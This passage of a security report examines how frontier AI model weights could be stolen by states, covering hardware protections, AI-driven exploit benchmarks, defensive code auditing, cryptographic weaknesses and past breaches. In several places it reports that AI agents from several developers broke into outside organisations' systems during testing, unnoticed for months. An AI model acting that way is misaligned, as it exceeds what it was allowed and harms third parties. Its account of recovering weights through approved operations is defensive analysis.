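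The remaining gap is that operations that are harmless individually could together reveal the weights. A chip may block every command to export the weights but still allow ordinary arithmetic. Multiplying a table of weights by a list of 0s with a single 1 gives one column of the table. An attacker who had compromised the server, and could choose the operations and read the results, could in principle recover the weights column by column. Signing the code does not prevent this, because the attack uses only approved code.

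Thiergart and colleagues see two promising remedies. One is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that leaves the main processor out of the trusted part of the system and has the AI chip's firmware check that tasks run in an approved order. The other is for a developer to merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that these leak nothing, alone or in combination. This wouldn't require the chipmaker's help, but it would complicate the developer's software. In their draft, the researchers leave open whether either remedy is feasible for the work developers need to do.

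It also leaves open whether suitable chips will exist in time for its target of 2028 or 2029. Security features take years to design into a chip, so a developer that wants them by then has to persuade chipmakers to start work now.

### A device that only runs the model

Gekker and colleagues judge that today's confidential computing was not built to withstand sustained attacks by the most capable adversaries. They say that even the best versions depend on dozens of components, and that a flaw in any one can expose the weights. If there were 30 components, and an attacker had an independent 2 per cent chance of finding a usable flaw in each, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 per cent. With three components, it would be about 6 per cent.

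They therefore propose a secure weight module, a sealed device that stores the weights and does all the computing with them. It would have no operating system, hypervisor or general-purpose instructions, only a fixed set of functions built into the hardware. They build on RAND's 2024 idea of a tamper-proof module and divide the job into parts.

| Part | Purpose | State in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
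| Interface | Answer requests while revealing as little as possible about the weights | Open research problem |
| Inference chip | Run the model with a few fixed operations, and keep the weights in a separate memory | Proposed, still to be developed |
| Tamper-resistant casing | Detect an intrusion and erase the secrets inside | Existing standards were not written with states in mind; estimates of development time run from 18 months to four years |
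| Attestation and key management | Prove that a module is genuine before anyone loads weights into it | Still to be designed for large deployments |
| Complete module | Combine all of the above | Probably several years from production |

Most of the existing components were designed for easier problems. The hardware security modules that guard encryption keys contain fairly simple circuits, and decades of cryptography research have established what they can safely reveal. A module for weights would have to contain the equivalent of a full AI chip, and no comparable research has established how much a model's answers reveal about its weights. Gekker and colleagues suggest returning only the most likely tokens, adding random noise and watching for suspicious patterns of requests. These measures could make the answers somewhat less useful to paying customers.

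The proposal's simplicity is an advantage. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a small design has a certain property, such as never sending data from one memory to another, but they can hardly do this for a commercial processor with billions of transistors. If such a proof covered the paths out of the weight memory, the developer would no longer have to rely on having found every flaw in the software outside.

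However, a module with only a few fixed operations might not be able to run newer models, because chips take years to develop and developers often change the structure of their models. Gekker and colleagues accept that the module may not work with all existing AI systems, and suggest aiming for a slowdown of less than 10 per cent. The makers would also need a safe way to install updates, since an attacker who could replace the module's internal software might undo its other protections.

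In RAND's example, the missing defences take five years to develop, which would mean they are ready in 2029. The 2026 estimate of "several years" suggests about that date or later, so work on the module doesn't seem to be ahead of schedule. The work also looks less like pure engineering than it did in 2024, because the interface and the casing still need research.

Breaking into the server around a finished module would no longer be enough to steal the weights, so the obvious targets for a state would become the design office, the factory and the people who manage the module's keys. Proving that the design is sound wouldn't rule out an attack through the factory, because the module built there might differ from the design.

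## What AI systems add to attack and to defence

Until sealed modules exist, a connected model's weights sit behind a lot of ordinary software, and any flaw in that software may help a thief. When RAND reached its conclusion in May 2024, AI systems could do little to find such flaws. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, said in 2026 that the best models of two years earlier could barely manage beginner-level hacking tasks. Models now find serious flaws and build working attacks on their own. Attackers and defenders can both use them, so RAND's judgement may now be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

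### What models can do to other people's software

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI agents turn a flaw into a working attack. The test used 898 real flaws: 520 from ordinary programs, 185 from V8 (the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code) and 193 from the core of Linux (the operating system on most servers). For each flaw, the agent received the source code, a description and an input that triggered the flaw, but not the fix. It had two hours to run unauthorised code on the target and fetch a secret value as proof. An AI judge then checked whether the agent had used the flaw it was given.

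The researchers first switched off the standard defences, such as shuffling where a program keeps its data in memory. They then repeated the successful attacks with the defences on.

| Model | Flaws exploited, defences off | Of these, still exploited with defences on | Extra successes through a different flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 90 |
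| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | 21 |

Ordinary defences stopped about seven in ten of Mythos Preview's attacks and more than eight in ten of GPT-5.5's. With those defences on, GPT-5.5 still broke into the Linux kernel eight times and Mythos Preview three times.

The results in the last column come closest to showing whether agents can find unknown flaws. Agents often found a more useful weakness near the one they were studying, and occasionally abandoned the assigned flaw to search the program for another. Some of these may not have been discoveries, because the tests used old versions of the software and the models may have been trained on descriptions of their flaws.

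The results probably understate what the models could do, because each had only one attempt per flaw, and Mythos Preview kept succeeding when the researchers gave it six hours. GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per attempt, or about $260 per successful attack when no defences were in place. OpenAI's usual safety filters blocked every attempt when they were on, but a state that runs its own model doesn't have to use filters.

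Models have also found thousands of flaws that nobody had reported. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counts 37,966 possible flaws that its Claude models found in open-source software in the year to 2 November 2026. Outside security firms checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 per cent. The published cases include flaws in Linux, OpenSSL and the web server nginx, which many online services depend on, and in runc and Firecracker, which keep programs apart on shared machines. A company that relies on such software to separate an exposed gateway from its model weights has less protection than it thought.

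A theft usually takes several steps, and models have become better at combining them. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI had told the model to attack and given it network access, so the result doesn't show how it would fare against a well-defended AI company. In AISI's separate set of 95 narrower tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 71.4 per cent of the expert-level ones and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

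Later models are stronger. In September, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would get its most powerful abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns* reports that AI agents from several developers also broke into outside organisations during evaluations in 2026.

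### Amateurs, experts and states

A model that can carry out attacks on its own doesn't necessarily turn an unskilled person into a capable hacker. RAND tested this for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 participants, who ranged from novices to people with technical training (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Half of them, chosen at random, had access to AI tools, and the other half had none. The participants attempted three complete attacks that involved moving through networks, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws.

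AI access made little clear difference to whether people completed the attack challenges. Hardly anyone completed the harder ones, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but neither difference was statistically significant. Novices' gains were largest on the opening questions, which suggests AI mainly helped them get started.

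The study was too small to rule out a useful effect. If all 157 people had attempted the same task and about half had succeeded, chance alone could have produced a gap of up to 16 percentage points between the groups (the usual 95 per cent margin). Splitting the participants by skill widens that margin. Refusals also limited the help that participants got from the models, since half of the people with AI access had at least one request refused.

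The trial is even weaker evidence about OC5. The newest models in it came out in 2025, before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. An OC5 operation has up to 1,000 specialists who don't need help getting started, and it can use models without safeguards. Models would let such a team examine far more software at once than its people could read. To measure that, researchers would have to give experts the latest models and let them run many agents for weeks.

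Cheap discovery probably helps weaker attackers most. In 2024, RAND scored a large supply of zero-days as probably out of reach for OC1 and OC2 attackers. At GPT-5.5's price, an OC2 attacker's $10,000 budget would pay for about 290 attempts. At the success rate in Wang and colleagues' test, about seven of those would produce working attacks against software with standard defences. This estimate assumes the attacker already knows of 290 flaws and can avoid the filters, but it shows that an amateur now needs little money to gain abilities that used to require an organisation.

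AI could help or hinder OC5 attackers. More zero-days would help a state get through several layers of defence, which was Nevo's main worry about large stockpiles. But whenever a defender fixes a flaw the state was saving, the state loses part of a stockpile it may have spent years building.

### Searching your own code first

A company can use the same models to look for flaws in its own systems before an attacker does. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. He described the number as representative of what AI is finding across the industry. The blogger who quotes this passage in Birchtree's *AI thinks different* has seen higher figures from other companies.

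A leading AI company that already took security seriously had thousands of weaknesses it didn't know about, and an attacker could have found some of them first. Those weaknesses are now gone, but the total doesn't show how many were serious, how many an outsider could have reached, or how many others remain.

A second search could help estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose another team had examined the same systems before the repairs and found 2,000 flaws, 1,800 of which were among the 18,000 found by the first search. The first search would then have caught about 90 per cent of all the flaws, so the total would be around 20,000. Together the two searches would have found 18,200, leaving about 1,800 undiscovered.

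The estimate is reliable only if the two searches tend to miss different things. If both teams use similar models, they will overlook the same flaws and conclude that few are left. In Wang and colleagues' results, for example, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 120, with 91 in common. This method would put the number of exploitable flaws at about 207 (157 × 120 ÷ 91), but other models and longer runs brought the actual total to 239.

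The same results suggest that a company should search with several models. Only Mythos Preview exploited 56 of the flaws, and only GPT-5.5 exploited another 26, so a defender who used just one of these models would have left flaws that an attacker could exploit with the other.

AI companies have an unusual advantage because they can search their own code for vulnerabilities with their newest models before anyone else can use them. According to AISI, the best open-weight models in 2026 performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was mostly six to ten months. A state with nothing better than open-weight models would be looking for vulnerabilities with a model several months behind the company's. The company's advantage would be smaller if the state had stolen a newer model or trained its own.

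### Finding flaws is now faster than fixing them

A flaw that has been found is still dangerous until someone fixes it. By 2 November Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629 of the flaws, or about 12 per cent. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* gives an earlier count, in which maintainers had fixed 97 of 1,596. Between the two counts, the share with a known fix doubled, but the number without one grew from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

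These figures make the delay look somewhat worse than it is. Maintainers fix some flaws without announcing it, and many reports were recent. Anthropic also sent more than 3,000 of the reports without an outside check, so some may be mistaken. But Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the low number of fixes also reflected a real problem, which it identifies elsewhere as a shortage of people to check reports and to write and release fixes. Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers.

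Anthropic's security team reported that Mythos Preview had turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each. RAND's list of measures for Security Level 3 (SL3) gives a company seven days to install critical fixes on production systems. That deadline was demanding in 2024, but it could now give an attacker most of a week to exploit a flaw before the fix is installed.

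From January 2027, Anthropic plans to use a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws instead of the usual 90 days, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The shorter deadline gives maintainers a reason to fix flaws quickly, but if they miss it, attackers will learn the details of a flaw they can still exploit.

With AI models, organisations repair their own code much faster. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, found and fixed 271 flaws with the help of Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a government account from June 2026, describes how British government departments used AI models to examine their online services and found 407 weaknesses. The departments fixed all the critical ones and saw no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407. The models cost £13,000, or about £32 per weakness.

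This difference explains why a company might want to own more of its software. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that Anthropic has put off training its next model, partly to improve its security, and is replacing outside software with its own, which Claude helps to write. Anthropic will be able to fix flaws in this software as soon as it finds them, and can leave out features it doesn't need. A spy who compromises an outside supplier will also have fewer ways into Anthropic's systems.

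However, new code has not had years of use to expose its mistakes, and fewer outsiders will read it. If Claude both writes and checks the code, the same blind spot could affect both. Anthropic also can't replace everything, since the chips and much of the software that controls them come from other companies.

Software that connects models to other systems may be especially vulnerable. Researchers at Alt Security found dozens of flaws in tools built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI assistants to other programs. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that many of the flaws still had no fix in late November. The researchers did not break into Anthropic's own systems, but agents inside AI companies may well use such tools.

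### Removing many flaws at once

Fixing flaws one at a time never shows that none remain. Making risky code unreachable is often better, because this protects against every flaw in that code, including those nobody has found.

Anthropic used Claude to look for such opportunities in 25 widely used open-source projects with more than five million lines of code. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes what Claude found in OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines. A stranger could reach 4,500 lines of code for an experimental feature before the program checked whether the feature was switched on. OpenSSH's developers then put about 20 per cent of its code out of reach of people who haven't logged in. The security researcher Halvar Flake called this approach "the one thing that reliably works", according to Constantin (2026), in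 *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code*.

Developers can also use programming languages that prevent nearly all memory errors, in which a program reads or writes data outside the space set aside for it. AI makes it cheaper to rewrite old programs in these languages. Most of the flaws that Anthropic has published in detail are memory errors, but several of the most serious on its list were of other kinds. One in the encryption library wolfSSL let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, and a safer language would not necessarily have prevented it.

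The kind of mathematical proof that suits small chip designs can also show that a program always behaves as specified. No AI company appears to have published such a proof for the software that guards its weights. The full software that serves a model is far too large for such a proof, but the 5,600-line monitor that Shi and colleagues built is about the right size. A proof would still cover only what the designers thought to specify, and would assume that the chip running the program works correctly.

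### Weaknesses in the encryption itself

Careful programming doesn't help if the mathematics behind the encryption is weak. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies had expected to take several years to adopt those standards but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done sooner.

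The US government already knew about the discoveries. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) called them, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat". The same day, it and two other agencies said that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", as CBS News reported in *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses as AI and quantum computing threaten*. The two statements are compatible. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam explains in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* that well-implemented encryption is not about to fail everywhere, but that spies are already storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later.

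Britain's National Cyber Security Centre agreed that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Smout's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reports that the centre's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new, "valid" and relevant to algorithms in current use. Whitehouse added that post-quantum encryption already protected 70 per cent of British internet traffic. The centre kept its targets of 2031 for the most important services and 2035 for the rest. The two AI companies intend to move about four years before the earlier target.

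Stored data is at risk if the time it must stay secret, plus the time its owner needs to change the encryption, is longer than the time until someone can break the old encryption. Suppose a model's weights are worth stealing for about a year after they cross a network, and the company finishes changing its encryption in mid-2027. A spy who recorded the last vulnerable transfer would have to decrypt it by about mid-2028. Weights are less exposed to this risk than diplomatic secrets, which can matter for decades. A company's training methods, however, may stay valuable for longer than any one model.

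A failure in digital signatures could be worse than one in encryption. Computers use signatures to check that an update comes from its real maker, and confidential computing uses them to prove to the developer that a chip is safe to send the weights to. If chips use any of the weak algorithms for this proof, a state might be able to forge it remotely, without the physical access that TEE.fail needed. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports the NSA's warning that signature checks built into hardware may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. So an AI company might have to replace some machines to be safe. Until someone names the algorithms, outsiders can't tell whether this applies to the chips that run frontier models.

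The discoveries also give states another reason to break into AI companies. CBS News notes that thieves might steal any code-breaking methods the companies find. A description of such a method could be only a few pages long, so an outflow limit designed to slow the theft of terabytes would not stop its theft. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. They appear to have continued, and argued in their statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

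In July, Anthropic used Claude to find a weakness in HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme that no production system used yet. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argued that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is choosing new ones anyway. A weakness that AI finds now may keep a bad algorithm out of the next generation of chips.

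### Who gains more?

In a letter in August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They also argued that defenders have a temporary advantage, a "defenders' window" in which to repair weaknesses that have built up for years, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). The argument has merit, although some of the signatories sell the models that defenders would use. A company can search all its code, settings and logs, while an outsider sees only part of the system. The company can also check each change before using it.

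Nicholas Carlini, a well-known hacker at Anthropic who worked on *ExploitGym*, is less confident. In March he told security experts that the rough parity between attackers and defenders over the last twenty years "seems like it's probably coming to an end", according to Hindustan Times' *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government's Nerves About AI*. An attacker needs only one important flaw, so the defender has to find and fix them all, and keep searching for as long as the software changes. If updates add ten flaws a month, and each month's search removes half of the flaws present, the number left after each search settles at ten. Better models would lower that number, but they would also help attackers find the remaining flaws.

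The defender's advantage also applies only to software. AI that fixes code can't stop an employee from taking a bribe or someone from tampering with a component at the factory. In RAND's scores, the six attack routes on which OC5 most exceeded OC4 all rely at least partly on people, physical access or isolated networks, so better code would do little to block most of them.

Suppose a top state has a 50 per cent chance of stealing a connected model's weights through software flaws, and an independent 30 per cent chance of stealing them through people or physical access. Its overall chance is 1 − (0.5 × 0.7), or 65 per cent. If AI-assisted repair cuts the chance of theft through software to 5 per cent, the overall chance falls to about 34 per cent. An isolated model with no software route would still face the 30 per cent chance. Under these assumptions, repair removes most of the risk added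 by connecting the model to the internet, but it doesn't reduce the risk from people or physical access.

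## What past break-ins show

Past operations show what states and others have reached, how they got in and how long they stayed hidden, though nobody can calculate the odds that a state will steal a model's weights. The victims include internet-connected companies with large security teams and organizations that kept their secrets on networks with no link to the internet. AI developers have had losses too, though so far of a different kind.

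### Connected companies

| Target | Way in | Time before anyone noticed | What the attackers took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2009 (Operation Aurora) | A zero-day in Microsoft's web browser | Probably months | Intellectual property, reportedly including code from its password system |
| Kaspersky staff phones, 2019 to 2023 (Operation Triangulation) | Messages that infected a phone without a click | At least three years for the oldest infections | Sound recordings, photos and locations |
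| Microsoft's cloud email, 2023 | Logins forged with a stolen signing key | A few weeks | Emails from 22 organisations |
| Microsoft's corporate email, 2023 to 2024 | A guessed password on an old test account | About seven weeks | Emails of senior executives and security staff, and some source code |
| US telephone companies, made public in 2024 (Salt Typhoon) | Known flaws in network equipment, and stolen passwords | Probably a year or more | Call records, some calls, and data about court-ordered wiretaps |

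The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) gives the fullest official account of any of these cases. The Board, a panel of US officials and private experts, traced the break-in to a single digital key that Microsoft used to confirm users' logins. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but delayed doing so. The key was meant to work only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let it work for business and government accounts too. With the key, a group linked to China could open essentially any mailbox on the service. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

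The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the break-in. Its staff had written an alert that relied on a log Microsoft provided only to customers who paid extra. The alert had raised false alarms before, and the activity could have passed for normal. Microsoft then examined 46 possible explanations, including that the attackers had a quantum computer. Nine months later, it still didn't know how or when they had got the key they used.

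This is worrying for AI companies, which also depend on small secrets that give access to large systems. But the Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the break-in was preventable and that other cloud companies had protections Microsoft lacked. The case shows that a rich and experienced company can defend itself badly, but it is much weaker evidence of whether a state could have got through a good defence.

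Attackers stole corporate email from Microsoft, which attributed the theft to Russia's foreign intelligence service. They tried common passwords until one worked on a forgotten test account that didn't require a second proof of identity. They used that account to reach executives' mailboxes, and later used information from the emails to get into source code and internal systems. At the time, Microsoft also ran the data centres that served OpenAI's models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts the email break-in among the security breaches at leading AI companies, but records no confirmed theft of model weights from any of them.

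Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese group that broke into at least nine American telephone companies, by the White House's count in December 2024. The attackers collected the call records of a great many people and listened to the calls of a few, mostly in government and politics. In August 2025, security agencies from 13 countries said they had seen the attackers exploit known flaws in routers but no zero-days. There is no official review like the one on Microsoft. The Cyber Safety Review Board had started one, but the US government dismissed its members in January 2025.

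So three of the five operations needed nothing that RAND would reserve for OC5. The states behind them may well have had better tools and seen no reason to risk them. An attacker who can get in with a guessed password would be foolish to use a zero-day, because the victim may discover and report it.

The attacks on Google and Kaspersky are better tests of what a state can do against skilled defenders. In January 2010 Google announced that it had detected a sophisticated attack from China the month before, part of a campaign that hit more than two dozen companies. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the security industry links the group that later stole Microsoft's key to this campaign and to a 2011 theft from the security company RSA. In the RSA theft, the attackers took the secrets behind login codes that tens of millions of people used. A group that has targeted keys and login systems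 for well over a decade seems unlikely to give up after one failed attempt.

The Triangulation attack was the most advanced of the five. Its targets included dozens of employees of Kaspersky, a Russian company that sells security software and tracks state hackers. According to Kaspersky (2023), a message arrived on an employee's iPhone, took complete control of the phone without the owner touching anything, and then deleted itself. The attackers used four zero-days. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Russian iPhone users* (2023) reports that they also exploited an unknown hardware flaw, and that Russia's security service blamed the US National Security Agency (NSA).

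The oldest traces of the attack dated from 2019, according to Securelist (2023), Kaspersky's research site. Analysts noticed it only in early 2023, when phones on the office Wi-Fi kept contacting unfamiliar servers. They then had to assume the attackers could hear them through the phones' microphones, so they met in person and sometimes put the phones in signal-blocking bags. The investigation took months, according to Securelist.

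The Kaspersky case suggests that a company guarding model weights would struggle to keep capable attackers out of staff devices, but might still protect the systems behind them. The attackers used four previously unknown flaws to get into phones for years. Kaspersky says they could reach only the data stored on those phones, and that its products and critical processes were unaffected. The company has an interest in saying so. It also suspected that it was not the main target, in which case the attackers may never have tried to go further. Outgoing traffic revealed the attack, and stealing a model would produce far more of it than stealing a few photos and recordings.

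### Isolated and classified systems

Air gaps have not kept determined attackers out either, though the attackers had to use different methods. In some of the losses below, attackers crossed an air gap, and in others someone who already had access took the secrets.

| Case | How it happened | Time before anyone noticed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz (Stuxnet) | Crossed an air gap, probably on removable drives | At least a year | Damage to about 1,000 centrifuges |
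| Classified US military networks, 2008 | Crossed from an infected flash drive | Not public | Malware on secret networks; any losses remain secret |
| CIA hacking tools, 2016 | An employee copied them | Nearly a year | Between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes |
| NSA files, to 2016 (Harold Martin) | A contractor took them home | Up to 20 years | Part of a hoard of about 50 terabytes |
| NSA hacking tools, 2010 to 2015 (Nghia Pho) | An employee took them home | About five years | Tools that Russian hackers reportedly copied from a home computer |
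| NSA hacking tools, published from 2016 (the Shadow Brokers) | Unknown | Perhaps three years | Tools that others then used in worldwide attacks |

Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, is the strongest evidence that a top state can reach a machine with no outside connection. It used four zero-days in Windows, and its makers knew in detail which equipment the targeted Iranian enrichment plant used and how to make it fail while the operators' screens looked normal. Yahoo News reported in 2019 that an engineer working for Dutch intelligence had helped get the malware inside. A small Belarusian security company discovered it in 2010, after it had spread to computers outside the plant. Researchers later found a version that had been circulating since 2007.

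But Stuxnet only had to get in, because it carried its instructions with it and did its damage on site. A thief who wants model weights also has to get terabytes out, and malware on an isolated network has no easy way to send them. The 2008 infection of American military networks also shows only that malware can get in. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, wrote two years later that malware from a flash drive had spread through classified systems and was ready to pass data to a foreign power. It is not publicly known whether it ever passed on any secrets.

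The insider cases involved enough data to be relevant to AI models. When the FBI arrested Harold Martin, a contractor who had worked for the NSA and other agencies, it seized about 50 terabytes of data. Not all of it was classified, and prosecutors never showed that Martin gave any to a foreign government. But he had taken secrets home from some of the world's most closely guarded offices for up to 20 years.

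In April 2016, Joshua Schulte, a software developer at the CIA, copied an archive of hacking tools from an isolated network at the agency. WikiLeaks started publishing them in March 2017. The CIA's internal reviewers, whose report was partly made public in 2020, could not tell exactly how much had been taken, only that it was between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The upper figure equals 17 copies of a 2-terabyte model.

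The review found that staff had shared administrators' passwords, the agency had no effective controls on removable drives, and nobody monitored what users did on the network. The CIA learned of the theft from WikiLeaks. The reviewers wrote that if Schulte had quietly given the tools to a foreign state instead, the agency might still not have known about the theft.

The CIA's case therefore looks much like Microsoft's, since both organisations had made basic mistakes and neither found the loss on its own. RAND's list for SL5 would have addressed some of the CIA's mistakes. Under its cap of 50 gigabytes a month, removing even 180 gigabytes would take nearly four months and require several people's approval each time. The air gap appears to have kept outsiders from reaching the archive, but it did not stop someone who worked there.

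Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers, an anonymous group, got the NSA's hacking tools. A careless or disloyal employee may have exposed them, or NSA hackers may have left them on a computer they were using to attack somebody else, where a rival found them. The second explanation wouldn't involve the NSA's isolated networks, so the case isn't evidence for or against air gaps. It does show how much harm stolen hacking tools can do. In 2017 one of them helped spread WannaCry, malware that locked computers around the world and disrupted British hospitals.

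### AI developers

The known losses at AI companies are much less dramatic. Early in 2023, an outsider got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI told its staff and board that April but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the intruder was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. The *New York Times* revealed the breach in July 2024 and reported that the intruder had not reached the systems where OpenAI built and kept its models. It is not publicly known how long the intruder went unnoticed.

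If OpenAI's assessment was right, a lone hacker read its internal technical conversations shortly before it released GPT-4. A state could presumably have done at least as well. The case also shows that the public may not learn of a break-in for more than a year. This one came out through the press.

The best-documented theft from an AI developer was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Ding moved more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to San Jose Inside's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The files covered Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, but did not include a model's weights. During this time Ding was negotiating with one Chinese technology company and founding another. Mint's *500 secret AI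 files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, an intern used Ding's identification card to make him appear to be in the office while he was in China.

According to the indictment, Google discovered the uploads in late December 2023, about 19 months after they began. It had learned that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence didn't show that Ding knew or intended at the time of the thefts that they would help the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stand. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports a sentence of one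 year minus a day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. The State Department later sanctioned Ding's business network, and he is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The court's decision no longer supports the common description of this case as Chinese state espionage. That may make it more troubling as evidence about security. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, yet it went on for about a year at a company that had rebuilt its defences after Aurora. A trained spy with a state's help should be able to do better. But documents are easy to hide among an engineer's normal work, whereas copying terabytes of weights to a personal account would probably have set off alarms.

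RAND wrote that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had been "irreversibly leaked". The clear case was Llama, which Meta offered to approved researchers in February 2023. Within about a week, somebody had posted the weights online for anyone to download. The four versions of the model had about 117 billion weights in total, or roughly 235 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

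The other was a model by the French company Mistral that appeared online in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed version of an older model. The copy carried a hidden mark, much like the label Brown and colleagues recommend for tracing stolen weights, but the mark did not stop the copy from spreading.

Nobody had to break into the developer's systems in either case. Meta and Mistral had given copies to outsiders, and someone passed one on. The leaks are therefore poor evidence about a company that keeps every copy on its own machines. They do show that a leak can't be undone, and that each extra person or organisation with a full copy makes one more likely.

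Most of the confirmed incidents of 2025 and 2026 were not thefts of AI models. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that someone had broken into Mixpanel, a company that analysed traffic on OpenAI's developer website, and taken the names and email addresses of some API customers. The breach did not involve prompts, passwords or models. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) described intrusions in which AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into systems outside those companies.

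No theft of a leading closed model's weights has become public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed and publicly documented case as of December 2025. A year later, a *Financial Times* investigation of security at OpenAI and Anthropic contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026).

### Why no theft has come to light

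The lack of reports that states have stolen model weights could mean that the companies' defenses are working. But there would also be no reports if states had stolen weights without anyone noticing, or if they had not yet tried very hard.

The lack of publicly known thefts is stronger evidence that none has happened if a theft would probably have become public. Suppose someone initially puts the chance that a state has stolen a leading closed model at 30 per cent, and thinks one in five such thefts would be public by now. Hearing of none should lower the estimate only to about 26 per cent (0.3 × 0.8 ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7)). If four in five would be public by now, the estimate should fall to about 8 per cent.

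The cases above support the lower rate of discovery. The CIA found out about the theft through WikiLeaks, which wanted publicity, as did the Shadow Brokers. A state that had stolen a model would want to keep the theft secret, and could use its copy in private.

Companies can miss even intrusions that start on their own machines. Intrusions by Anthropic's models began as early as April 2026, but the company discovered them only in July, when it checked after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, said, "Anthropic found these hacks because they started looking for them" (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*).

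A theft might be even harder to spot if the model had never been released. When somebody misuses a stolen copy of a public model, outsiders might recognize it by its style or its mistakes, but they would have nothing to compare an unreleased model with. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that unreleased models are also the more valuable targets for a rival state.

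This reasoning has limits. Moving terabytes leaves more traces than copying a folder of tools, American intelligence agencies watch their Chinese and Russian counterparts closely, and spies and officials sometimes talk. So if a theft has happened, a government may well know about it and have chosen not to announce it, which would leave the public record just as empty.

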